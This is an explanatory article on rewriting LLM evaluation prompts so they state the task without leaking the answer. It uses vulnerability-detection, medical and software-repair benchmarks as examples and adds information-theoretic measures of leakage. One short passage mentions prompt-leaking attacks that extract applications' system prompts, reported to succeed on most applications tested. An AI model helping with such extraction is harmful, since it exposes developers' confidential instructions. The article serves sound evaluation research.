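# Removing the answer from evaluation prompts while keeping the task specification

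## What does it mean for a test prompt to give away the answer?

A large language model takes a text prompt and produces text in reply. To measure how well a model does a task, a tester collects cases with known answers, puts each case into a prompt, and counts how many replies are right. The count measures skill only if the model needs that skill to answer correctly, and sometimes it doesn't, because the prompt already contains the answer or enough of it for a good guess. For example, a security test may ask a model to find the flaw in code that always has one, and a medical test may use a patient history that a doctor wrote after making the diagnosis.

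The remedy is to rewrite such prompts so that they still state the task and the allowed answers but do not hint at which answer is correct. This practice has no settled name or founding study, and work on it is scattered across code security, medical diagnosis, software repair, multiple-choice testing and text classification. "Regularising" a prompt here means rewriting it into a common neutral form. It is unrelated to regularisation in machine learning, which is a penalty on model weights during training.

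### The parts of a prompt

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of AI evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full procedure of a test: the choice of items, the format of the prompts, the way of querying the model and the scoring. An item is one test case, meaning the material for the model to judge together with its correct answer, which the tester holds back. Here is the material of one item, a short function in the programming language C:

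```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The function reserves sixteen bytes of memory and then copies a name of any length into them. A long enough name overruns the space, and attackers can sometimes use an overrun of this kind to take control of a program. So the code is flawed, and the tester knows it. A prompt for this item could read:

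```
Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable.

[the function above]

Reply with one line: "Verdict: SAFE" or "Verdict: VULNERABLE".
```

The first line is the instruction. Its wording comes from *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on C/C++, Java and Python code. The function is the case text, the material of the item itself. SAFE and VULNERABLE make up the label set, the full list of allowed answers, which stays the same for every item. The last line also sets the output format. The instruction, label set and output format together form the task specification, which a tester can write in full before looking at any item.

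The target label is the correct answer for this item, here VULNERABLE. The prompt contains that word, but this doesn't give away the answer because the prompt presents SAFE as an option in the same way. Only the tester's records should link this function to its correct label.

Real prompts are longer but have the same structure. Shahriar and colleagues built each prompt from an instruction, a code snippet and a fixed output schema. The schema required a single structured record with a YES or NO verdict, a line number, a confidence level and an explanation of at most ten words. A separate standing instruction told the model to act as a security reviewer. They kept the code and schema constant and varied the instruction and the remarks around it, so any difference in verdicts between two conditions had to come from the wording.

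Many prompts also contain worked examples, which are solved items that show the model what to do. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without them. Its "zero-shot" prompts contain only a base prompt and the item under test. Its "few-shot" prompts add 100, 200 or 300 worked examples from the same dataset, in the same input-output form as the item, and these examples stay fixed throughout the evaluation. For the greeting function, a worked example would be another function followed by its verdict.

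A lighter variant shows only what a reply should look like. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of a small model trained to detect vulnerabilities, ends its prompt with two example replies. One reports a flaw with its number in the CWE list, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and the other reports no flaw. With only one example, the model might have copied the verdict along with the format.

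### From replies to a score

A tester has to turn each free-text reply into a label before counting results, and output formats exist largely for this purpose. In the strictest setting of *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automatic grading, the prompt requires a reply of the form "Final answer: X", and a small program extracts whatever follows those words. Shahriar and colleagues used a program to search each reply for a record that fitted their schema, and queried the model again if there was none.

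Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used two methods side by side. In the first, a program searches the reply for the names of the labels. If it finds exactly one, it takes that label as the model's answer. If it finds none or several, the item gets no label and so cannot match its target.

The second method takes the answer from the model's token probabilities instead of a written reply. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The tester compares the tokens that stand for the labels and takes the most likely one as the answer. Pecher and colleagues point out that this ignores how large the probabilities are. Suppose VULNERABLE gets 0.0003 and SAFE gets 0.0002. The method records VULNERABLE, although the model was almost certain to write neither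 label.

Once every item has its label, accuracy is a simple fraction:

accuracy = (items whose label matches the target label) ÷ (all items)

For a task with two labels, testers usually report other rates besides accuracy, because accuracy does not show which kind of error a model makes. Recall is the share of flawed items that the model labels as flawed. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it labels as flawed. Precision is the share of its "flawed" labels that are correct.

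Data from Shahriar and colleagues show why recall alone is not enough to judge a model. Their C/C++ test had 435 flawed snippets and 435 sound counterparts. With the neutral instruction quoted above, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick flagged about 397 of the flawed snippets (a recall of 91.3%) and about 395 of the sound ones (a false positive rate of 90.8%). It was therefore right on about 437 of the 870 snippets, an accuracy of 50.2%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

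A test must include sound code snippets as well as flawed ones to expose a model that always answers "vulnerable". *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026) notes that such a model has 100% recall and 50% precision on a balanced test. According to the same paper, many earlier studies used only flawed samples, which leaves the false positive rate undefined.

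### Four versions of the same prompt

The greeting function can now go into four prompts that differ only in how much they reveal.

| Version | Instruction | Case text |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "A security scanner marked this function as vulnerable. Decide whether it is safe or vulnerable." | The function as above |
| Presupposes the answer | "Find the security flaw in this function." | The function as above |
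| Contains the answer in the case text | "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable." | The function under the name `greet_bad`, with the comment `/* FLAW: no length check */` |
| Neutral | "Review the following code to identify whether it is safe or vulnerable." | The function as above |

The first three contain an answer leak, text that helps a model reach the target label without the ability under test.

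In the version that states the answer, a model can copy the scanner's verdict without looking at the code. Shahriar and colleagues tested whether models would follow such a verdict by telling them that a snippet "was marked VULNERABLE in an automated security analysis". They attached this sentence to both flawed and sound code, so it was false for half of the items in the balanced set. In a test made up only of flawed code, the same sentence would give the correct answer to every item.

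"Find the security flaw" is a presupposing instruction because it makes sense only if there is a flaw to find, even though it doesn't state a verdict. The output format can make this worse. If the model may reply only with a line number, it can't say that the code is sound. A presupposition can also favour the opposite answer. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* includes a pair of instructions that ask the model either to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" or to "identify potential violations" of them. The first leans towards judging the code secure and the second towards finding a fault. Shahriar and colleagues concede that these are different tasks, not two wordings of the same task.

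The third version has a faultless instruction, but its material gives away the answer. The function name and comment in the table follow a real and widely used source, the Juliet Test Suite from the US standards institute NIST. It holds 64,295 test cases in C and C++, each with a flawed function and a patched one. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reprints a pair. The flawed function's name begins with the catalogue number and name of its weakness and ends in `_bad`, and a comment inside reads "POTENTIAL FLAW". The patched function is called `goodG2B` and has a comment that begins with "FIX". A model could sort the functions perfectly by reading their names. Before using the C and C++ part of Juliet, Nie and colleagues removed all comments, replaced the revealing function names with random ones and deleted the catalogue numbers.

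Some prompts fall between these versions. One in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) ends with a neutral question, asking for "HAS_VUL" or "NO_VUL". But its list of weaknesses to check includes the true one, and comments reading `//potential` mark the path through the code where the vulnerability lies. The model still has to decide whether the code is vulnerable, though much of the searching has been done for it. This spoils the test only if the tester meant to measure searching too.

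The fourth version has clean case text and a neutral instruction, meaning one that doesn't favor any of the allowed answers. The model may still favor one, as Llama 4 Maverick did when it flagged nine in ten sound snippets under this instruction, but the version ensures that this leaning comes from the model rather than the tester.

One way to keep prompts neutral is to withhold the correct answer from whoever writes them. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents can recover evidence, has a language model write each question from the actor, the date, the type of event and a phrasing style, without seeing the answer. A check then rejects any question that contains the answer or a phrase that leaks it. After repeated rejections, the system uses a fixed, neutral template instead.

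### Other things called leakage

An answer leak is in the prompt, so it helps even a model that has never seen the test. It is easy to confuse with contamination, in which the test items were in the model's training data, so the model can recall the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one base model from the Chinese company Baidu reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. Neutral wording does not fix contamination, and NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private.

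"Prompt leaking" is a security problem in which users coax an application into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with more than 80% of the 1,200 applications they tried in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*.

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named the effect of irrelevant words in a prompt on the output "semantic leakage". Given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". The word "yellow" influences the reply, but it can't give away the answer because this prompt has no correct answer.

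### How a rewrite can fail

A tester who tries to clean a prompt can still leave the answer in it. Deleting the comment from the third version above doesn't help if the function is still named `greet_bad`. Other remnants are harder to find. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models two accounts of the same emergency patients and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. One account was a summary of the kind medical benchmarks use, based on hospital records written after the diagnosis. The other drew on notes from the patient's arrival and on earlier medical history. The models were right 39.7% of the time with the summaries and 25.4% with the arrival accounts. Zhu and colleagues then deleted the diagnostic terms from both. All the scores fell a little, but the gap barely changed, going from 14.2 percentage points to 14.8.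 Symptom words such as "melena", the black stool that points to bleeding in the gut, remained in the text. A doctor could have learned of some of these symptoms at the bedside, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on what hindsight contributed.

The opposite failure is to remove the task along with the answer. Pecher and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it lacks a clear instruction, a definition of the labels, or both. The models' written replies to such prompts often scored no better than chance, because the models tended to continue the text instead of classifying it. An overcautious editor could create the same problem in the greeting function prompt by deleting "safe or vulnerable" and the two verdicts in the last line because one of them is the right answer. The model would then receive only a piece of C code and a request to review it, and may well reply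 with advice on variable names instead of a verdict.

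## Where does the task specification end and the answer begin?

The prompt for a vulnerability test should include the phrase "safe or vulnerable", which contains the correct answer to every item, but not the comment `/* FLAW: no length check */`, which also contains the correct answer. Three criteria help to sort such texts. The first is constancy, which means that the text is the same for every item. The second is added information, which means that an observer (any person or program that tries to predict the target label) can learn something from the text beyond the permitted evidence. The permitted evidence is whatever the tester wants the model to work from, such as the code without its comments. The third is availability, which means that someone using the model in practice would have the text when asking.

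A definition of "vulnerable" that appears in every prompt meets all these criteria, and the flaw comment fails all of them. The hard cases meet one criterion and fail another.

### Text that never varies

A sentence that appears in every prompt gives a model no information about which items are flawed, but it can still change the score. Suppose a test has 100 flawed programs and 100 sound ones. Under a neutral instruction, a model flags 60 of the flawed programs and 20 of the sound ones. When the tester switches to "Find the security flaw in this program", the model flags 90 flawed programs and 50 sound ones.

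| | Neutral instruction | Presupposing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs flagged | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Sound programs flagged | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Accuracy on all 200 | (60 + 80) ÷ 200 = 70% | (90 + 50) ÷ 200 = 70% |
| Accuracy on the flawed programs alone | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the sound programs alone | 80% | 50% |

The model has become more likely to say "vulnerable" but no better at telling flawed programs from sound ones. It gains thirty correct verdicts on the flawed programs and loses thirty on the sound ones. A tester with only flawed programs would see accuracy rise by 30 points and might conclude that the new wording had made the model more skilful.

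Between these extremes, if a share p of the programs is flawed, accuracy changes by 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3(2p − 1). With three flawed programs for every sound one, accuracy rises 15 points, from 65% to 80%.

Some constant text improves the model's judgement, which is the purpose of a task specification. A clear definition of the weakness might raise detections from 60 to 70 and cut false alarms from 20 to 10, for an accuracy of 80% on the balanced set. On the flawed programs alone, the definition would look like a weaker version of the presupposing instruction, because it would add 10 points where that instruction adds 30.

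Constancy is a poor guide in two situations. The first is when every item has the same label. The label then has no uncertainty, so by definition no text can carry information about it, not even the sentence "every program in this test is vulnerable". Someone who knew how the tester had put the set together would score 100% without opening a file. The model doesn't know how the set was put together, so it can learn every answer from that sentence.

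The other situation arises when constant text lets a model infer the answer from something else in the prompt. For example, the sentence "Functions whose names end in `_bad` are flawed" could appear unchanged in every prompt. This is harmless if the tester has replaced the names, but with the original Juliet files it would let a model sort the functions without analysing any code.

### Text that varies from item to item

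Other texts differ between items and sometimes name the target label outright. How much such cues are worth depends on how common they are and how often the model follows them. Let a be the model's accuracy without any cue, q the share of items that contain one, and f the share of those items on which the model follows it. Assume for now that every cue is correct, that cues fall on easy and hard items alike, and that the model is as likely to follow a cue on an item it would have got wrong as on any other. The correct answers then come from three places:

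- items without a cue: (1 − q)·a
- items with a cue that the model follows: q·f
- items with a cue that the model ignores: q·(1 − f)·a

Adding these up and cancelling gives

measured accuracy = a + q·f·(1 − a)

With a = 0.6, q = 0.3 and f = 0.9, measured accuracy is 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.708, or 70.8%. The leak adds almost 11 points even though seven items in ten are clean. As a real example, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports that 37 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a screened set, have the solution in the issue text or discussion. That makes q about 0.07, and with the same a and f the leak would add 2.7 points.

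The factor (1 − a) is there because a cue helps only on items the model would otherwise have got wrong, so weak models gain more than strong ones. With the same q and f as before, a model at 50% rises to 63.5% and a model at 90% rises to 92.7%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 29. If the models also differ in how readily they follow cues, their ranking can change. A model with a = 0.65 that follows only 30% of the cues ends at 68.2%, behind the weaker model at 70.8%.

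Cues can also be wrong. If a share c of them is correct, the formula becomes a + q·f·(c − a), and the cues lower the score whenever c is below a. Shahriar and colleagues attached a scanner verdict to their code that was correct for half of the balanced set. This makes c 0.5, so a model that follows the verdict moves towards 50% accuracy.

### Measuring what the text adds

The accuracy formula covers cues that name the label. Many texts only hint at it, and for those a tester needs a finer measure. Information theory offers one in bits. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the label Y, which is one bit when two labels are equally common. The mutual information between a text and the label is the amount by which reading the text reduces that uncertainty. Since the permitted evidence E is supposed to reduce it as well, the obvious measure of a leak is what the suspect text T removes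 on top of E:

I(T; Y | E) = H(Y | E) − H(Y | E, T)

This measure is useless on a well-made test, where the evidence determines the label. H(Y | E) is then zero, so T has no uncertainty left to remove. The code of the greeting function, for example, is enough to establish that the function is flawed, so the comment pointing out the flaw scores zero bits, as would the sentence "The answer is VULNERABLE". These zeros are correct for an observer with unlimited computing power, who would have worked out the flaw from the code. But the test is meant for models, which often fail to do so.

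Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, yet someone without the key learns almost nothing. Their remedy is to fix in advance what the observer can do. They define a "predictive family" V, a set of prediction rules such as all linear classifiers or all possible settings of one neural network. The uncertainty that remains for this observer after reading X is the V-entropy:

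H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any rule f in V can reach

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that the rule f gives to the correct label after reading X. A rule that is certain and right pays 0 bits, and one that gives the correct label a probability of one half pays 1 bit. The V-information from X to Y is the drop in this cost:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule, but the two can differ when V is narrower. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans, but it can add a great deal of V-information because the observer couldn't decrypt the message alone. Similarly, a comment that points out a flaw in code can add V-information for a reader who couldn't find the flaw alone. Xu and colleagues also prove that text independent of the label has zero V-information for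 any such family V, so a constant sentence scores zero.

What a leak test needs is the conditional version, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, introduced for studying what the inner layers of language models encode:

I_V(T → Y | E) = H_V(Y | E) − H_V(Y | E, T)

Each term uses the best rule in V for its own input. Suppose the best rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on every item with the code alone, and 0.95 with the comments as well. The log losses are 0.737 and 0.074 bits, so the comments supply 0.663 of the 0.737 bits that this observer lacked after reading the code. For an observer without limits, both losses would be zero.

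Hewitt and colleagues gave the predictor both inputs at once because the common alternative undervalues material that fills gaps in the baseline. That alternative was to train one predictor on the new material and another on the baseline, then subtract their scores. Suppose comments name the label on three items in ten. A predictor trained only on the comments would get those items right and guess the rest, for 65% accuracy. If a predictor trained only on the code reaches 75%, subtraction values the comments at minus 10 points. A predictor trained on both would reach 82.5%, since it could copy the label where a comment names it and use the code elsewhere.

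The result also depends on the choice of observer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", and leaks are relative to the observer in the same way. The flaw comment greatly helps an observer that can barely read C but does not help one that finds every overrun unaided. The factor (1 − a) expresses the same dependence. The family V should therefore resemble the models under test. The match is never exact, because Xu and colleagues require that the family can ignore its input when it is useless. A model that only receives a prompt has no built-in way to do this, and an added sentence can make its answers worse.

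Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, put the conditional formula to work on text that may contain a label. Their subject was written explanations of answers, and they wanted to know whether an explanation adds anything to the answer it explains. They trained two copies of a language model to predict the label. One copy, g′, saw only a baseline sentence that merges question and answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". The other, g, saw the baseline b and the explanation r. The score for a single item with label y is

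log₂ g[r, b](y) − log₂ g′[b](y)

The score is positive if the explanation adds new support for the label, near zero if it only repeats the baseline, and negative if it points to a different label. Older accuracy-based measures gave a high score to the empty sentence about mushrooms because it contains the answer, which makes the answer easy to predict.

A tester looking for leaks would do the same subtraction but leave the label out of the baseline. The mushroom sentence would then score high instead of near zero. The same words count as no information or as a complete giveaway depending on what the baseline contains, and the formula doesn't determine which baseline is right.

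### What would be known in real use

One way to choose the baseline is by what information would be legitimately available, an idea older than language models. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available". Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, give the example of a model that predicts high blood pressure from data that include the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs. A new patient has not yet been prescribed the drugs, so the model would lack its most useful predictor. If the patient already takes them, the prediction adds little.

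Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into three broad groups and divide all of them except illegitimate inputs into subtypes. Whether an input is legitimate depends on the problem, and judging it takes knowledge of the field, so they ask researchers to argue that each input is legitimate.

When records are dated, a rule can replace part of the judgement about what to remove. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a study that predicts students' results from their activity on a course website, allows a prediction at time t to depend only on records from time t or earlier. It also requires removing later records before computing totals and averages. Otherwise, a row marked "week 3" could contain a student's average over the whole term, including the final weeks.

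The order of filtering and summarizing matters for prose as well. A hospital summary condenses the whole stay and is written by someone who has seen all of it, so deleting the diagnosis afterwards comes too late. Zhu and colleagues found that such deletions hardly narrowed the gap between summaries and notes written on arrival.

The information a prompt may include depends on the claim the tester wants to make. A programmer who runs a scanner has its verdict, so a test of the programmer, scanner and model together may include it. If the tester wants to know whether the model can find flaws by itself, the prompt may not include the verdict.

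### The true weakness type, for flawed and repaired code alike

The criteria give different results for a prompt in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. The study collected 2,000 pairs of programs, each with a vulnerable version and its patched counterpart. The prompt lists the true weakness type and marks the relevant path through the code for both versions.

Both versions in a pair have the same type, so the type doesn't indicate which one is vulnerable. The type varies across the whole test, but exactly half of the programs of each type are vulnerable, so guessing from the type alone would do no better than chance.

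Knowing the weakness type can help a great deal when the observer also has the code. Suppose an observer has time to check a program for only one of ten weaknesses and always checks correctly. Without the type, it picks the right weakness one time in ten and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. With the type, it is always right. The type raises accuracy by 45 points even though it carries zero bits on its own, and only the conditional formula reflects this gain. Including the type spares the model the search for the right weakness to check, but the model must still decide whether the flaw is present.

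Someone checking an alert from a scanner may well have both the type and the path, while someone auditing unfamiliar code has neither. The prompt is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model can confirm or dismiss an alert, but it makes finding vulnerabilities easier than it is in real use.

That affects the study's main conclusion, that earlier tests underestimated models by showing them code without its context. Most models were 50 to 55% accurate on functions alone, while the best, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% in the full set-up. But the full set-up adds the marks along with the context and uses different grading, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain is due to context.

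The pairs do guard against another kind of inflation. A model that says "vulnerable" at random with probability p judges both versions correctly in p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%. DeepSeek-R1 got both right in 37%. Pushing a model towards "vulnerable" doesn't improve this score. In the earlier example of 200 programs, the presupposing instruction lowers the share of fully correct pairs from 48% (0.6 × 0.8) to 45% (0.9 × 0.5), if the verdicts within a pair are independent.

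### A bug report that contains the fix

In tests of software repair, the model must write a patch, a change to the code that passes tests the model can't see. The prompt usually contains a bug report, and some reports say how to fix the bug. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says that keeping the fix in may be valid if the reports the agent will receive in real use are equally explicit, but that it changes the task if the tester claims to measure whether the agent can infer fixes from ordinary reports.

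*How Do Developers Deal with Security Issue Reports on GitHub?* (2021) found a possible fix in 0.7% of security reports but in 23.13% of the discussions that followed. An agent that starts work when the report arrives would almost never see a fix, while one that starts after a week of comments often would. A benchmark that includes the whole thread in the prompt measures performance in the second situation, even if it is described as measuring the first.

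People making requests to coding agents write even less. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 real requests with the problems in two widely used benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, by counting the kinds of information in each, such as a problem statement or environment details. The real requests contained 1.4 kinds on average, compared with 2.9 for the benchmark problems. Of the real requests, 64.2% contained only a problem statement, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark problems. *RealSWE* concludes that benchmarks probably overestimate performance in practice. That seems right, though most of the extra material doesn't leak the answer. Environment details make a bug easier to find without naming the repair. They can be part of an honest report, but they still fail the test of availability for the typical user.

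Availability can also guide the wording of a single sentence. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging distributed systems, allows its bug reports to describe what a user would see but not how the bug works internally. Reports cannot mention the earlier change that introduced the bug, so they give a range of affected versions instead. *DDBench* also bars sentences "whose inverse is effectively the fix". For example, a report that the program "does not call Y after Z" tells a programmer that the fix is to call Y after Z.

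The opposite risk is leaving out something the model needs to be told. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 119 tasks whose hidden tests required something the instructions never mentioned. Most of the repairs were short additions, such as an exact value, a string or an ordering. For example, the instructions for a task from the *vuls* project now state that the program removes the suffix ".app". The paper also repaired 18 tasks whose instructions gave away too much, either by describing the known solution one file at a time or by revealing values that the tests check for.

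Exact values thus appear as missing specification in one group and as leaked answer in the other, so the form of the text can't separate the two. A workable criterion is whether a skilled programmer could have worked out the value. No programmer can deduce which of two equally good error messages a test expects, so a model that lacks this detail can only guess. A value that follows from a correct calculation is part of the answer, because the evaluation is meant to measure whether the model can do the calculation.

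Ordinary mutual information is useless for detecting leaks but good at separating the task specification from the answer. An arbitrary requirement leaves even an observer with unlimited computing power uncertain, so H(Y | E) stays above zero until the prompt states the requirement, whereas a value that could be calculated leaves only observers with limited computing power uncertain. Some tasks can't be fixed by either stating or omitting a requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* dropped 22 tasks whose tests checked incidental details of how the reference patch was written. No one could guess those details from the instruction, and stating them would have given away the solution.

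### A grader that holds the reference answer

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* uses a second model, GPT-4o, to judge the tested models' explanations. GPT-4o's prompt contains the official description of the vulnerability, its type and the line-by-line patch. This material would give a tested model the answer, but the grader needs it to decide whether an explanation matches the true cause. For vulnerable code, the grader answers "MATCH" or "MISMATCH", and it cannot tell which is correct from the reference answer alone, without comparing it with the explanation. The reference answer is also available whenever grading happens, because grading requires one. In a manual check of 99 of these judgements, 91 were correct.

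A grader's prompt can also leak information. GPT-4o's prompt reveals that the explanation is about the vulnerable version of the code, and therefore that the tested model's verdict was right, so GPT-4o might accept the explanation too easily. To counter this, the prompt includes a warning that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

An evaluation can reveal the answer if information from the grader reaches the tested model. In the study's strict mode, when a model flags a patched program for a reason unrelated to the original flaw, the system tells it to set that finding aside and look again, for up to four rounds. Only patched programs can trigger this message, so it reveals the target label to anyone who knows the procedure. The scoring limits the damage here because the study's lenient mode already counts such replies as correct, and the extra rounds can only turn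 some of them into false alarms.

In a test that scored only the final verdict, the same message would leak the answer. Jarmak's rule for second attempts, which applies here, requires a retry signal that the working system could get for itself, such as a compiler error or a failed unit test. If the signal comes from the hidden answer, the result should carry the label "oracle-assisted".

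## How is an instruction rewritten so that it no longer names the answer?

The six steps below take the answer out of an instruction and leave the task in. They combine practices from several studies. Here is a prompt for the greeting function that needs all of them:

```
You are a security reviewer. The function below has a buffer overflow.
Find the line that causes it, explain the flaw and write a fix.
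```

[the function]

Reply in this form:
Verdict: VULNERABLE
Line: 3
Reason: strcpy copies the name without checking its length
Fix: [corrected code]
```

After the rewrite, it reads:

```
You are a security reviewer. Is the function below SAFE or VULNERABLE?

Assuming that callers pass valid pointers and that an attacker chooses the data, a program is SAFE if no input lets the attacker crash it, run code or read secrets, and VULNERABLE if some input does.

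[the function]

Reply with three lines:
Verdict: SAFE or VULNERABLE
Line: the number of the most relevant line, or "none"
Reason: at most ten words, whatever the verdict
```

For half of the items, VULNERABLE comes before SAFE throughout the prompt.

| Step | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark every word that depends on the target label | Nothing yet | Unmarked text, such as "You are a security reviewer" |
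| 2. Turn presuppositions and commands into a question | The claim that there is a flaw and the order to find it | The subject of the task, which is the security of the function |
| 3. State the whole label set, with a definition of each label, in the same words for every item | The name of this item's weakness | The word "vulnerable", now beside its alternative |
| 4. Vary the order of the labels across items | Any advantage one label gets from always coming first | The labels and definitions, word for word |
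| 5. Add items for which the presupposed answer is false | The certainty that the answer is VULNERABLE | The original flawed functions |
| 6. Fix the output format without using the target label as the sample | The sample verdict, line and reason, and the demand for a fix | A verdict, a line and a reason that a program can extract |

### Finding the words that depend on the answer

For step 1, a tester can place the old instruction above an item with the opposite label, such as a repaired greeting function:

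```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%s", name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

`snprintf` writes at most sixteen bytes here, so a long name no longer overruns the buffer. Any wording in the instruction that is now false or impossible to follow depends on the target label. This includes the references to a buffer overflow, the line that causes it, and a fix, because the function no longer has an overflow. A search for the word "vulnerable" would have found only the sample verdict and missed these references.

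Some slanted phrases pass this check. A reviewer who finds no violations in sound code has still obeyed "identify potential violations", one of the wordings Shahriar and colleagues tested. The tester has to catch such phrases by judgement.

Step 2 replaces the marked words with a question. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), a study of how language models yield to a user's framing, cites controlled experiments in which models yielded substantially more when the user's input was not a question. But rephrasing an instruction as a question does little if the question still gives away the answer. "What is the flaw in this function?" presupposes a flaw, just as the original command did, and "This function is vulnerable, right?" states the answer before asking for it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines the effect of such tag questions on 106 models.

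A neutral command is also acceptable, such as the one from Shahriar and colleagues, in which the word "whether" leaves the verdict open. Questions may even lower accuracy somewhat. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models place texts on ordered scales, for example from "very negative" to "very positive". When they changed the instruction from a command to a question, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. Neither version presupposed an answer, so the drop came from the wording alone.

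### Presenting the labels

The definitions in step 3 should settle borderline cases as well as clear ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification in political science, the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft three rules of at most ten words each for every task: when to answer yes, when to answer no, and which cases are tricky.

The line about valid pointers in the rewritten prompt is a rule for tricky cases. Without it, a model could reply VULNERABLE even for the repaired function, because the function may crash if a caller passes a null pointer, an address that leads to no data. The tester would count that reply as an error, though it is defensible.

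Leaving the labels unexplained can do damage that barely affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues used numbers as labels, and their standard prompt listed which number stood for which class. When they removed this list, Qwen3-8B had to infer the meanings from the worked examples. Its accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, but the share of answers that changed when they reversed the numbering rose by 48.8 points. The model was probably relying on the numbers' usual meanings, which happened to be right in the normal order.

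Wang and colleagues tested ten frontier models on 200 sentences from film reviews, once with 1 as "very negative" and 5 as "very positive" and once with the scale reversed. Even with the list in place, the reversal changed the meaning of between 8.5% of answers (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). In six of the ten models, with random sampling on, it changed significantly more answers than repeating the prompt did. Reversing a numbered scale is a bigger change than swapping two words, so the effect on "SAFE or VULNERABLE" may be smaller.

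Step 4 spreads the effect of such a preference evenly over the labels but does not remove the preference from the model. Suppose a model judges 80% of the items correctly and picks the first label on the other 20%, where it is unsure. If VULNERABLE always comes first, the model flags all of the flawed functions and 20% of the sound ones. If each label comes first half the time, it flags 90% of the flawed functions and 10% of the sound ones. Accuracy on a balanced set is 90% in both cases, but the fixed order makes the model look biased toward flagging functions.

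The tester should randomize the order of the labels, separately for flawed and sound items. If VULNERABLE came first more often for flawed functions, the order would leak the answer. Alternatively, the tester can run every item in both orders and merge the results, which doubles the number of runs. When Wang and colleagues averaged over label orders in this way, accuracy changed by about one point.

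With more than two labels, reversing the list is a weak check because a label in the middle stays where it is. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) instead used five random orders for each of 300 items per dataset, with small models that answer questions about images. On average, a new order changed 5.0% of the answers to general questions, 10.6% of those about pet breeds and 24.4% of those about satellite images. For topic classification, *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) gives a clean wording, "Which topic does it belong to from the set", followed by the topics, but notes that the result still depends on their order.

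### Changing the items and the reply

Step 5 changes the test set rather than the prompt, because if all the code is flawed, a model that always answers "vulnerable" will be right every time, even when the question is neutral. Shahriar and colleagues had only flawed snippets for Java and Python, so they could report only recall for those two languages.

The best added items differ from the originals only in the property being tested, as the repaired greeting function does. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct and a buggy solution for each of more than 700 programming tasks. Both solutions came with the same task description, so the description could not reveal which one the model had received.

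Their study also shows why step 6 matters. They asked in every prompt whether the code met the requirement. The shortest prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. A second also required a brief explanation of either verdict. The longest required an explanation and a corrected program only after a "NO", so a model that approved the code had nothing more to write.

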